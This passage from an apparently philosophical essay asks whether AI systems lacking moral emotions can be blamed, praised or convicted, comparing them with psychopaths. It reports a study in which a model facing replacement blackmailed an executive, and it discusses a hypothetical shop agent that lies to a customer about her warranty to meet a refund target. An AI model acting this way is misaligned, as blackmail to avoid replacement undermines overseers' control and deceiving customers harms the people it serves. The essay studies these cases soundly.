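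A language model can learn to talk well about morality from people who have feelings, whether or not it has any. Competent talk is strong evidence of feeling only if a system without feelings would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of systems with feelings would talk competently about morality after training on human writing, and that 95% of systems without feelings would too. Someone who initially gave a model a 10% chance of having feelings should raise that estimate only to about 10.4% after hearing it talk competently.

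Novelli answers one version of this worry. Ned Block imagined a program that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Stuart Shieber calculated that even the whole universe couldn't store enough replies for a conversation of more than about 37 seconds, so no real machine could work this way. A language model instead learns patterns that let it produce new replies, and it can do this well, though no one has shown that it feels anything.

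Novelli's inference is closely related to the one from psychopaths to machines. If nothing without feelings could be morally competent, then anything morally competent must have feelings. Someone who accepts this and sees how well language models now answer moral questions must conclude either that the models feel something or that their answers don't amount to real competence. Véliz would conclude the second. But then the models' answers can't count against her view, however good they become, and she has to argue for it from what understanding is.

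### Emotion-like states in language models

Since 2026 the discussion has been able to draw on what happens inside language models as well as what they write. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate", and had the model write many short stories about characters with each emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They called the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

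The patterns appeared in fitting situations even when nobody mentioned an emotion. When a user said he had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the researchers raised the stated dose toward a dangerous level. Some examples are closer to moral emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, describes a request to help get young, low-income users to spend more. The "angry" pattern was active while the model worked out why this would be harmful.

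The patterns also affected what the model did. In one test it played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases, though the version Anthropic released rarely does so. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail, which recalls the idea that psychopaths do harm partly because fear doesn't restrain them. With a very strong "angry" pattern, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, which Nerantzi's "amoral calculator" would not have done.

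Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's internal activity. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head.

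Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster and her body prepares to act. They see nothing comparable in Claude, whose emotion patterns influence its output as any other feature of the context might. They suspect that the researchers found concepts of emotions rather than emotions. They also object that each pattern is too consistent, since the same emotion produces varied activity in human brains. This objection is weaker, because they themselves say that an emotion needn't take any particular physical form. The first is more serious, and to address it researchers could look for lasting changes in how a model processes information, not just in what it writes next.

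*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that changing a model's behavior by strengthening a pattern doesn't show that the emotion is the model's own. A model uses its concept of fear to predict what frightened people will write, so interfering with that concept will change what it writes. Better evidence would be a state that changes with the system's own history and circumstances, and that human writing about emotions can't fully explain.

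In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of thousands of everyday situations without changing the act. One narrator, for example, bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings, by up to 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. In a second set of cases, the added emotions made models rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones up to 20% of the time. People who judged the altered situations showed no such systematic shifts. The most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were affected much less than the smaller ones.

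The results suggest that some models let emotional wording stand in for moral reasons. They don't suggest that the models felt anything, since the emotions in this experiment belonged to the narrators. Remorse was an exception, because it made acts seem *more* acceptable. Perhaps the models gave the narrator credit for being sorry, but being sorry makes him a better person without making his act more acceptable. A psychopath is supposed to judge badly because other people's emotions mean too little to him, whereas these models gave too much weight to emotions that were irrelevant to the question.

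None of this research shows whether a language model feels anything, and it matters for moral understanding only on some views. If Véliz is right, an unfelt pattern called "guilty" brings a model no closer to understanding guilt, and on Semler's view the model doesn't need to feel guilt anyway. The findings matter more if emotions contribute to moral understanding through their effects, such as drawing attention to a person's distress and giving it weight in a decision. In people the feeling and these effects normally occur together, so experiments on psychopaths can't show which of them moral understanding requires. Researchers can look for the effects in a language model by changing its internal states and watching what it does, but they don't yet have a comparable way to find out whether it feels.

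## Whether the excuse carries over to AI systems

Many philosophers say that psychopaths' lack of moral understanding excuses them from blame. Whether the same excuse would cover an AI system that lacks moral understanding, either because it feels nothing or for some other reason, depends on what kind of thing the system is.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to handle complaints and has told it to keep refunds low. Rosa writes that her fridge has broken down after eleven months. The agent looks up her order, which shows a twelve-month warranty, but tells her the warranty ran out last month. She believes it and buys another fridge. If someone asks the same agent whether it is wrong to mislead a customer like this, it says yes and explains that she would lose money the shop owes her because she trusted the agent.

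### An excuse, an exemption or no agent at all

There are three reasons why Rosa might be mistaken to blame the agent. The agent might have an excuse, as it would if the shop's records had shown the wrong date. It might be exempt from blame, like a young child. Or, like a fridge, it might not act at all in the sense that matters for morality.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives examples that fit these three verdicts.

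| Verdict | Example | Did it do wrong? | Is blame fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent with an excuse | Kanav, who steals a coworker's dog because someone coerces him | Yes | Not for this act |
| Exempt agent | Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without meaning to and only partly understands that it is wrong | Yes | No |
| No agent | A patch of ice on which a pedestrian slips | No | No |

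Semler calls beings like Lennie "deontic" moral agents, meaning that they can do wrong even if they are not responsible for it. A deontic agent must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally. Full responsibility also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. Semler tentatively classes psychopaths with Lennie, since it would be strange to say that a psychopath who hurts someone has done nothing wrong.

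One objection is that such people are responsible to a lower degree. Semler replies that a being either can do wrong or cannot, even though responsibility comes in degrees. Children are a difficult case for this reply because they seem to become capable of wrongdoing gradually. Still, a being that does wrong without deserving blame is clearly different from a patch of ice, which can cause harm but cannot do wrong.

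The comparison with psychopaths can therefore support at most an exemption for AI systems. A psychopath plans, chooses and acts, and philosophers who excuse him say he does so without understanding why his acts are wrong. If the shop's software doesn't act at all, Rosa has no reason to blame it, but its lack of moral understanding doesn't explain why. Her fridge also lacks moral understanding, and nobody would mention that to explain why it isn't to blame for breaking down.

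### The case that language models do not act

Calling the shop's software an "agent" doesn't settle whether it acts. Semler thinks moral agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that existing AI systems have none. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models by a different route:

1. Only a being that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
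2. To commit itself, it must have thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Language models can do neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second step by comparing a person with a thermometer. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are like the reading. If so, Rosa ended up with a false belief, but strictly speaking, the agent didn't lie to her.

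The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software then selects one, often partly at random. Suppose the model gave "expired" a probability of 70% and "valid" 30% (the numbers are invented). Another customer with the same complaint might have been told the truth. Keshet argues that this variation isn't a choice between honesty and deceit, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

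Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but something in the model may still resemble choosing. Developers can switch off the random element so that the model always produces the most likely word. If the model decides anything, it does so when it uses Rosa's message, her order and the shop's instructions to compute a higher probability for "expired" than for "valid". Keshet also says that models don't sample during training. This is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. This doesn't give the model commitments, but it makes it harder to dismiss everything the model does as a reflection of patterns in human writing.

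Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so a system with the right organization would have beliefs whatever it was made of. Keshet replies that the right behavior doesn't show that a system's states mean anything *to the system*, but this leaves it unclear what would. His most useful evidence is an example in which a model says people ought to keep their promises, then justifies breaking them in a later conversation and can't reconcile the two. Researchers can test for that kind of inconsistency, and future models may do better.

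Semler's argument is also open to new evidence. On one theory of mind, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain its behavior, and Semler thinks that for existing systems it isn't. That was more plausible for a chatbot answering single questions than it is for an agent that works on a task for hours. Knowing that the shop's agent is trying to avoid refunds helps predict what it will tell the next customer. Keshet would say that describing the agent as "trying" is merely a convenient way to talk. It is a serious possibility that language models are not agents, but neither argument establishes it.

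### Brophy's criteria

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that companies and regulators need standards that don't depend on settling this question. He proposes ten criteria for judging a language model by what it does. Its conduct should stay within the range people could defend, fit the context and reflect consistent values. It should acknowledge reasonable disagreement, resist manipulation, accept correction, give useful explanations and work without constant supervision. It should also respond imaginatively to new problems and, by meeting the other criteria, deserve people's trust.

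An explanation can be useful by this standard even if it doesn't report what caused the model's decision. Brophy calls this "sound confabulation". He answers the charge that all this is "moral fakery" by saying that people also often construct their moral reasons after the fact, and that safe and fair behavior matters most when a system drives a bus.

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and sets responsibility aside, so his criteria don't answer Keshet. They help a shop decide whether to use an AI agent. Rosa's agent fails them, but even meeting all ten would not make a system a fitting target of blame for its mistakes.

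### What the theories of responsibility say about Rosa's case

Suppose the shop's agent does act. Under theories based on responsiveness to reasons, its responsibility then depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. Perhaps it would tell Rosa the truth about the warranty if she mentioned that she keeps her insulin in the fridge, but would still mislead her if she mentioned only that the fridge is blue. That would be some evidence that it can recognize a moral reason and act on it. Since Fischer and Ravizza accept weak responsiveness in acting on reasons, such an agent could come surprisingly close to meeting their standard. If it were honest only in emergencies, it would fail Brink's stricter standard.

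An agent that misled Rosa in every version of the story, however serious the consequences, would have a better claim to exemption. Even if it could explain why deception is wrong, the explanation would not be evidence that it can act on moral reasons, because it never affects what the agent does.

Talbert and others who tie blame to the attitude an act expresses would ask whether the agent showed disregard for Rosa. It could see her order and didn't treat her loss as a reason to tell her the truth. A human clerk who did that would show disregard, even if he gained nothing and had no grudge against her. On this view, he doesn't need moral understanding to deserve her resentment. So if the agent has attitudes toward people at all, its lack of understanding doesn't excuse it, and its best defense would be that it has no such attitudes.

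Even if it has some, the deception may not express them. Perhaps the agent would have told Rosa the truth if she had worded her complaint differently, or if the shop had deleted one line from the agent's instructions. In the second case, the disregard looks more like the shop's. Attributing it to the model would be more reasonable if the model misled customers for many different businesses whenever it had a target to meet.

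Judgments of attributability depend on the same facts, but it is also unclear whose character is being judged. It could be the character of the model, which thousands of businesses may use, or of the model combined with this shop's instructions. "Dishonest" could accurately and usefully describe either. It would give the shop a good reason to replace its agent, as "cruel" gives John's brother a good reason to avoid John.

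Accountability is harder to establish. Suppose Rosa finds her receipt and writes an angry message, and the agent apologizes and refunds her money. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately, because they will sometimes make mistakes. This is sensible engineering, but a system can respond usefully to blame without deserving it. The shop's agent may have learned only that apologies calm customers. If it lacks moral understanding, it presumably can't see Rosa as someone entitled to make moral demands, so on Watson's view the psychopath's exemption applies to the agent almost unchanged.

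### Learning morality from what people say

Levy's argument from content might also excuse the agent. He thinks psychopaths merely track how others use "wrong". As support, he notes that in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in how well offenders sorted moral from conventional wrongs. This doesn't surprise him, because intelligence helps people notice patterns in how others use words. The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for picking up such patterns.

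If the agent knows the rule against deceiving customers only as something people say, it is like Levy's anthropologist when she breaks a local rule she doesn't accept. What it told Rosa would then have little moral content, and Rosa should blame it very little.

Some agents write notes to themselves before they act. Suppose this one writes that the reply would be dishonest and then concludes that the refund target comes first. Levy thinks it is worse to disregard a moral reason one is aware of than to miss it, so the notes would make the agent look more blameworthy. But they wouldn't settle whether it was aware of a moral reason, because they may not describe what produced the reply. Even if they do, the agent might mean by "dishonest" only "what people call dishonest".

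The comparison with the anthropologist is imperfect, though, because she has moral beliefs of her own, which she brought from home and can contrast with those of the people she studies. Any moral views a language model has must come from its training, so having learned them from other people doesn't show that they aren't its own. Children learn most of their morality from other people too. Levy would do better to ask whether the agent, having learned the rule, now treats a customer's loss as a reason.

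Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many such systems would do so only by deferring to human moral judgment, and so would not be responsible for what they did. Aleks took his friend's word about a single shortcut, but an agent that deferred to people about everything would have a much weaker claim to be acting on its own judgment.

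### Whether a machine's good deeds deserve praise

Philosophers who write about psychopaths mostly discuss blame. For AI systems, the question of praise is at least as pressing, because they give people so much help and good advice. Suppose Rosa wrongly assumes that her warranty has expired and asks only what a repair would cost. This time the agent tells her that she is entitled to a refund, although doing so makes its target harder to meet. The agent did the right thing, but it isn't clear that its act has moral worth, meaning that the agent deserves moral credit for it.

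A correct moral verdict deserves little credit on its own. If a man says that cheating customers is wrong, he is right, but we wouldn't usually admire him until we saw him turn down a chance to cheat one. The same applies to a language model, however well it explains its verdict.

Nomy Arpaly thinks what matters is whether someone responds to the features that make an act right. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he has learned to believe that he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to what makes helping Jim right. Semler agrees that Huck responds to moral reasons but denies that he is praiseworthy, since he is a teenager whose moral understanding has not developed enough. Semler's denial is hard to accept, because most readers admire Huck precisely for doing right by Jim in spite of what he has learned.

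If Arpaly is right, an AI system might earn credit without meeting a demanding standard of moral understanding. But its reason for telling Rosa about the refund would have to be that the money is hers. If it told her because honest answers get better customer ratings, it would be like a shopkeeper who gives the right change only to protect his reputation. Brophy points out that a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck. Such a model would share Huck's mistaken beliefs, and it would lack his decency unless something else in it counteracted those beliefs.

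In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the same idea of acting for the right reasons to argue against autonomous weapons. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes their main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, never attacks civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow. But the harm he causes means nothing to him, and he never takes it as a reason to hold back. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe a racist soldier who obeys the same rules but kills out of hatred.

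Just war theory traditionally requires a country to go to war with the right intention. Purves and his coauthors extend this requirement to individual soldiers, and argue that people who make life-and-death decisions must make them for the right reasons. An autonomous weapon can't do this, so anyone who objects to sending the sociopath should also object to sending the weapon. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if such weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

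Dombrovszki replies that driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, so the argument applies to machines that most people welcome. Comparing the weapon to a sociopath raises another difficulty. The sociopath's reasons matter because he is an agent, and his army could have sent someone who took killing seriously. If an autonomous weapon is no more an agent than a landmine is, it can't have the wrong reasons, and we should examine the reasons of the commander who uses it. Purves and his coauthors could answer that a landmine doesn't select its victims, but if selecting them amounts to a decision, the weapon begins to look like an agent. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human does the killing.

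Semler objects more broadly that handing moral decisions to a system, even one whose outputs are reliably correct, replaces what should be a moral action with mere behavior. This objection doesn't require the machine to be an agent. How much it matters surely depends on the decision. Rosa wants her money back and has little reason to care whether the refund has moral worth. But if she wrote to a friend about her mother's death and learned that software had composed the kind reply, she could reasonably feel that she hadn't received what she thought she had.

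### Makers who choose a character

An AI system may have a further claim to exemption because the companies that develop language models try to decide how their models will behave, whereas nobody designed John to be callous.

The nearest human case in the literature is JoJo, whom the philosopher Susan Wolf invented. He is the favorite son of a sadistic dictator and grows up watching his father at work. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and on reflection he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong.

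Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people agree. They gave each student one of three versions of the story, with 30 students per version, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Version | Average blame |
|---|---|
| JoJo is a cruel dictator, with nothing about his childhood | 5.8 |
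| His father raised him in a country cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
| The same, but at 21 he spends a year abroad and sees leaders treat people with respect | 4.93 |

The isolated upbringing reduced blame significantly, but nobody thought it removed blame entirely. The year abroad made no significant difference. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people thought JoJo should have known better but made some allowance for how hard this would have been. They also distinguish ignorance from incapacity, since JoJo's not knowing that his cruelty is wrong doesn't mean he couldn't have found out. The samples were small, and a survey can show only what people think JoJo deserves, but the results still count against treating a bad upbringing as an obvious exemption from blame.

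A language model's training text contains most of the moral views anyone has written down, so the model isn't isolated as JoJo was. If the shop's agent misleads customers, ignorance of the alternatives is a poor explanation. But its developers have more control over it than Jo the First had over his son. Jo the First set an example that JoJo followed, whereas developers can choose which answers to reward and test the result before releasing it.

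Gudmunsen considers whether this kind of design undermines responsibility, and compares it with Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Beth has a fuller life and works less, so the dean hires scientists to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is glad to. Some philosophers think Beth is as responsible as Ann, because responsibility depends only on what a person is like now. Others, including Mele, think it also depends on how she came to be that way. Gudmunsen agrees with the second group and concludes that designed systems generally aren't autonomous enough to be responsible, though some kinds of design might produce systems that are.

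A model's original training is more like JoJo's childhood than Beth's case, because the model had no earlier values for the developers to replace. Retraining is more like Beth's case. If the developer learns about Rosa and trains the model to be honest with customers, the change may be quick and thorough, whereas Brink found no good evidence that any treatment works for psychopaths. Brophy counts this readiness to accept correction as a virtue in a language model. It would be alarming in a person, since an employee who adopted whatever values his latest supervisor preferred would hardly have a character of his own.

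The possibility of retraining doesn't settle whether the agent deserved blame. If a pill cured John's callousness tomorrow, his brother could still resent what John did to the dog. But being able to retrain the agent does make blaming it less useful, because the developer can change its behavior without reproaching it. It also gives the developer more to answer for, because a developer that knows its model misleads customers and could stop it is choosing to leave the model as it is.

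### Who answers to Rosa

Keshet says that responsibility for language models stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. This is right, but it doesn't follow that one of them is fully to blame every time something goes wrong. Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, there might be nobody we could reasonably blame. Schieman disagrees in *The Soldier's Share*, arguing that our moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for such killings.

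Writers on technology call the problem Sparrow describes a "responsibility gap". Semler thinks a real gap can arise only if the system is capable of doing wrong. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and it carries off the money, the giraffe has done nothing wrong that anyone must answer for. The manager did wrong by giving it the job, and can answer for that. If the bank had instead hired a psychopath who was exempt from blame, he would do wrong by taking the money, and perhaps nobody would be fully responsible for that wrong, however foolish the manager had been.

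In Rosa's case, blame depends largely on what people knew. If the shop's managers expected the agent to mislead customers and were happy to let it, they deceived her, much as if they had written the message themselves. If they set a refund target and never checked how the agent met it, they were careless. The developer shares the blame if its tests showed that the model deceives people when it has a target to meet, and it sold the model without fixing this or warning anyone.

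The total blame for a harm isn't fixed, so excusing one party doesn't necessarily shift blame to another. Jo the First is to blame for how he raised his son, but this doesn't cancel whatever blame JoJo deserves, and exempting JoJo wouldn't make his father guilty of every murder JoJo committed. If the shop and the developer had both taken reasonable care, nobody might deserve much blame for what the agent told Rosa, but the shop would still owe her the refund.

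## Psychopaths and AI systems in criminal law

Many philosophers would exempt the man who robbed a gas station because he had left his wallet at home, but almost any court would convict him. Under criminal law, a court considers whether he committed the crime, including whether he meant to, and then whether he was a responsible person when he did it. Someone can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a seven-year-old can take a neighbor's bicycle and mean to keep it, but in most places she is legally too young to be guilty of theft.

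Nerantzi uses this distinction to identify the difficulty with AI systems. Some legal scholars think certain systems can form intentions in the technical sense criminal law requires. The greater obstacle to convicting one is that it may not be a responsible person, which is also the psychopath's best defense. The law has traditionally given much more weight to whether a defendant could reason and choose than to whether he could feel anything for his victim.

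### Knowing and appreciating in the insanity tests

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tories were persecuting him, shot and killed the prime minister's secretary. A jury acquitted him, and the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. Under the test they gave, a defendant is insane if "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" kept him from knowing "the nature and quality of the act he was doing", or from knowing that it was wrong. Many English-speaking jurisdictions still use a version of it.

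The robber knew that he was hitting a man with a piece of wood and that this was wrong, on either of the usual readings of the word. English courts take "wrong" to mean "against the law". In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin told the police he supposed they would hang him for it, which showed he knew it was illegal. Some American courts ask instead whether the defendant knew that society would condemn the act. Levy's anthropologist could know what the people she studies would condemn, and a psychopath who uses "wrong" in inverted commas could know what his own society would condemn.

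The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Section 4.01 excuses a person who, because of mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity either to appreciate the criminality [wrongfulness] of his conduct" or to conform his conduct to the law. Each state can choose "criminality" or "wrongfulness". "Substantial capacity" allows for degrees of incapacity, and "appreciate" suggests something deeper than "know". If appreciating an act's wrongfulness meant treating it as a reason not to act, a severe psychopath would have a good claim to the defense in a state that chose "wrongfulness".

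The drafters tried to prevent this with the section's second paragraph, which excludes "an abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct". That answers Wootton's charge of circularity, but the word "only" may leave psychopaths outside the exclusion, because psychopathy also shows itself in traits such as superficial charm. When a federal appeals court adopted the Code's test in *Wade v. United States* (1970), it left this paragraph out, partly because it could hardly imagine a disorder that fit the description.

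Psychopaths have gained little from the loophole. In 1984 Congress limited the insanity defense in federal courts to "severe" mental disease or defect, and the Senate committee explained in its report that a pattern of antisocial tendencies would not qualify. English courts have sometimes made a partial concession. In 1960 an appeal court reduced Patrick Byrne's murder conviction to manslaughter because doctors had testified that he was a sexual psychopath who had great difficulty controlling his impulses, but it left his life sentence in place.

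### Maibom, Morse and Sinnott-Armstrong

Maibom argued in 2008 that psychopaths are sane by the M'Naghten test and should not have an insanity defense. She accepts that they have deficits in both empathy and practical reason, but denies that these deprive them of moral understanding, because people can acquire it in more than one way. A devout person may refrain from violence because God forbids it, without thinking much about the victim's pain, and nobody would call him insane for that. The coldest psychopaths also tend to reason better than the impulsive ones, so each kind keeps some of the relevant abilities.

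The Model Penal Code is harder for her, and she grants that there is a good case that psychopaths lack *substantial* capacity. She replies that psychopathy is essentially a moral disorder. By her conservative count, 15 of the 20 items on Hare's checklist describe moral problems. Excusing someone for being a psychopath therefore comes close to excusing him for being bad, which would defeat the purpose of criminal law. She adds that psychopaths who commit murder almost always do so for gains such as money or revenge, which suggests that they can control themselves.

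The evidence about murder supports her view that psychopaths have enough control, but a person can plan a killing carefully without appreciating why it is wrong. Her argument about badness is less convincing, because calling a trait a vice doesn't settle whether the person could have seen what was wrong with acting on it.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse, also writing in 2008, would excuse severe psychopaths from crimes that violate other people's moral rights. He thinks they lack moral rationality, so the best reasons not to hurt anyone don't influence them. Most people wouldn't beat a gas station attendant even without the threat of prison, but that threat may be the only thing stopping a severe psychopath. On this view, a severe psychopath who robbed the attendant might have a defense to robbery but not to driving without a license, since many other drivers also get a license mainly to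 avoid a fine.

Maibom and Morse disagree about what psychopaths are able to understand, which the experiments leave open, and about what the law may fairly demand. The robber could have stayed out of prison by going home for his wallet, and he was able to see that this was in his interest. A delusional man has no such opportunity. The robber's opportunity makes it easier to justify locking him up than to justify condemning him, which a conviction also does. Cleckley came to regret giving the impression that he thought psychopaths blameless, and Hare thinks they know enough to be accountable.

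Sinnott-Armstrong proposes holding dangerous psychopaths in secure confinement to protect other people, without punishing them. This would avoid condemning people who can't appreciate what they did, but it might be worse for them than prison. A sentence for robbery ends when the robber has served what he deserves, whereas protective confinement could last as long as he remains dangerous, which could be for life if no treatment works.

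American constitutional law would also be an obstacle to Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not keep holding a man found not guilty by reason of insanity once he was no longer mentally ill, even though doctors testified that he still had an antisocial personality and might be dangerous. Five years later, however, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the Court let a state confine sex offenders whose "mental abnormality" made them dangerous. The proposal would probably need courts to accept psychopathy as a disorder serious enough to justify confinement, although they have mostly refused to excuse defendants because of it.

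### Nerantzi's demand for consistency

Courts convict psychopaths, and hardly anyone thinks they should convict AI systems. Writers who oppose convicting AI systems often mention that such systems lack moral emotions. Psychopaths lack them too, or have very little of them, and Nerantzi argues that we should treat this lack in the same way in both cases:

- If missing moral emotions keep AI systems outside criminal responsibility, they should count in favor of excusing psychopaths.
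- If psychopaths are criminally responsible without moral emotions, the absence of those emotions can't by itself exclude AI systems.

These two claims are nearly equivalent. A person with inconsistent views can make them consistent either by excusing psychopaths or by no longer relying on emotions when discussing AI, and consistency alone doesn't favor either option.

Nerantzi suggests that how readily scholars deny that "morally blind" AI systems can be responsible gives us a new reason to reconsider how we treat psychopaths. But the scholars usually list several other things AI systems lack, including consciousness, sentience and autonomy, so their confidence is only weak evidence that moral blindness alone rules out responsibility. The argument challenges only people who would still exempt an AI system if it were conscious, could suffer and chose its own goals, but felt no guilt or compassion.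 Anyone who would convict such a system can consistently convict psychopaths.

Nerantzi claims only that the law's treatment of psychopaths removes one obstacle to convicting AI systems. How much of that obstacle it removes depends on why the law convicts psychopaths. Philosophers influenced by Scanlon say that being able to reason about one's conduct is enough for responsibility, and if courts convict psychopaths on that ground, their practice is a real precedent. If Maibom is right that psychopaths have moral understanding, convicting them is no precedent for convicting a defendant that has none. Courts might also have a practical motive, since coldness is easy to fake and many defendants who were not psychopaths would try a defense based on it. That concern about evidence has no bearing on what responsibility requires.

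### Whether a defendant must be able to suffer

The most important difference between psychopaths and AI systems in criminal law is the capacity to suffer. Several writers argue that a machine that feels no pain can't understand retributive punishment or experience it as punishment. Nerantzi notes that legal theorists seldom discussed the capacity to suffer as a requirement before AI, because every defendant had it. She thinks it may also matter for psychopaths, given the evidence that callous people tolerate more pain. Higher pain tolerance seems a weak reason to excuse anyone, because prison punishes mainly by taking away freedom, and a man who is easily bored and used to doing as he likes may hate prison more than most people do.

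So the difference matters, but more for punishment than for guilt. Suppose the robber had an accident the next day and fell into a permanent coma. Sending him to prison would be pointless, since he could no longer experience it, but he would still have been responsible for the robbery. Similarly, an AI system can't suffer, which is a good reason not to punish it for retribution, but this doesn't by itself show that the system wasn't responsible. That conclusion also requires Véliz's claim that a being that has never suffered can't understand what it means to hurt anyone.

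Deterrence may not require suffering. Nerantzi points to the economic theory of criminal law, which treats a penalty as a price. Suppose an AI agent that trades in a market can make $1 million by manipulating it, with a 20% chance of being caught. If the agent is trying to maximize expected profit and would lose only the fine if caught, any fine above $5 million makes manipulation unprofitable on average. The agent would obey the law without dreading anything, much as a calculating psychopath might.

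But the fine deters the agent only because its goal includes the money, and it is the owner who loses that money. The owner or developer could also change the agent's goal directly. Fining the company that runs the agent would give the company a reason to make that change, without a court having to decide whether the software was guilty.

Nerantzi thinks the choice between excusing both psychopaths and AI systems and holding both responsible reveals a disagreement about the purpose of criminal law. If a conviction is meant to be a true judgment of whether someone is blameworthy, psychology and neuroscience matter because they can show what the defendant is able to understand. If criminal law exists to help people cooperate, responsibility is a status that a community gives, and people might one day give it to machines. The relevant research is then about how people deal with machines. A legal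 system might not have to choose between these purposes, though. It can use murder convictions to express a true judgment about the murderer and also convict companies for practical reasons.

### Liability without moral agency

Several proposals would let courts convict AI systems without deciding whether they are moral agents. Nerantzi describes two that come with reservations. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch base culpability on "insufficient regard" for interests that the law protects. An AI system could show this if it had the functional equivalent of enough reasoning and decision-making ability. Talbert and others similarly hold that blame responds to the attitude an act expresses, but Abbott and Sarch don't say the system would be morally blameworthy.

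Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2020) compare AI systems with subclinical psychopaths, who are criminally responsible even though they have no moral motive to obey the law. Lagioia and Sartor argue that the same standard should apply to an AI system that is aware of its actions and their effects, and that rationally pursues its own or its user's expected benefit. The law doesn't ordinarily distinguish between people who refrain from theft out of sympathy and people who refrain out of fear of the police, so it is hard to see why motive should matter for a machine.

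Both pairs think they have shown only that criminal responsibility for AI is possible. They concede that we would gain nothing from punishing AI systems, and take no position on whether the systems are morally to blame. This is a serious concession, because possible benefits are the usual reason for extending the criminal law to something that is not a person in the ordinary sense.

Corporations are the main example of that kind of stretching. Where the law allows it, a court can convict a company, though the company feels no guilt and has no body to imprison. Gabriel Hallevy concludes that criminal responsibility doesn't depend on moral agency. Ying Hu keeps the connection but describes moral agency in a way that both companies and AI systems could satisfy. The precedent shows that a criminal defendant doesn't need feelings of its own, but a company is made up of people who have them. When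 a court fines the company, its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, and they can respond by running it differently. An AI system has no such people inside it, and the law already applies to the people around it.

### Statutes that deny AI systems personhood

Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems without asking what the systems understand. Legal personhood is, roughly, the ability to have legal rights and duties, and companies and ships have long had it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols of Idaho warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then passed the first law of this kind. The *Personhood Status* (2023) section of the Idaho Code says that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate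 objects "shall not be granted personhood". It does not affect existing corporations.

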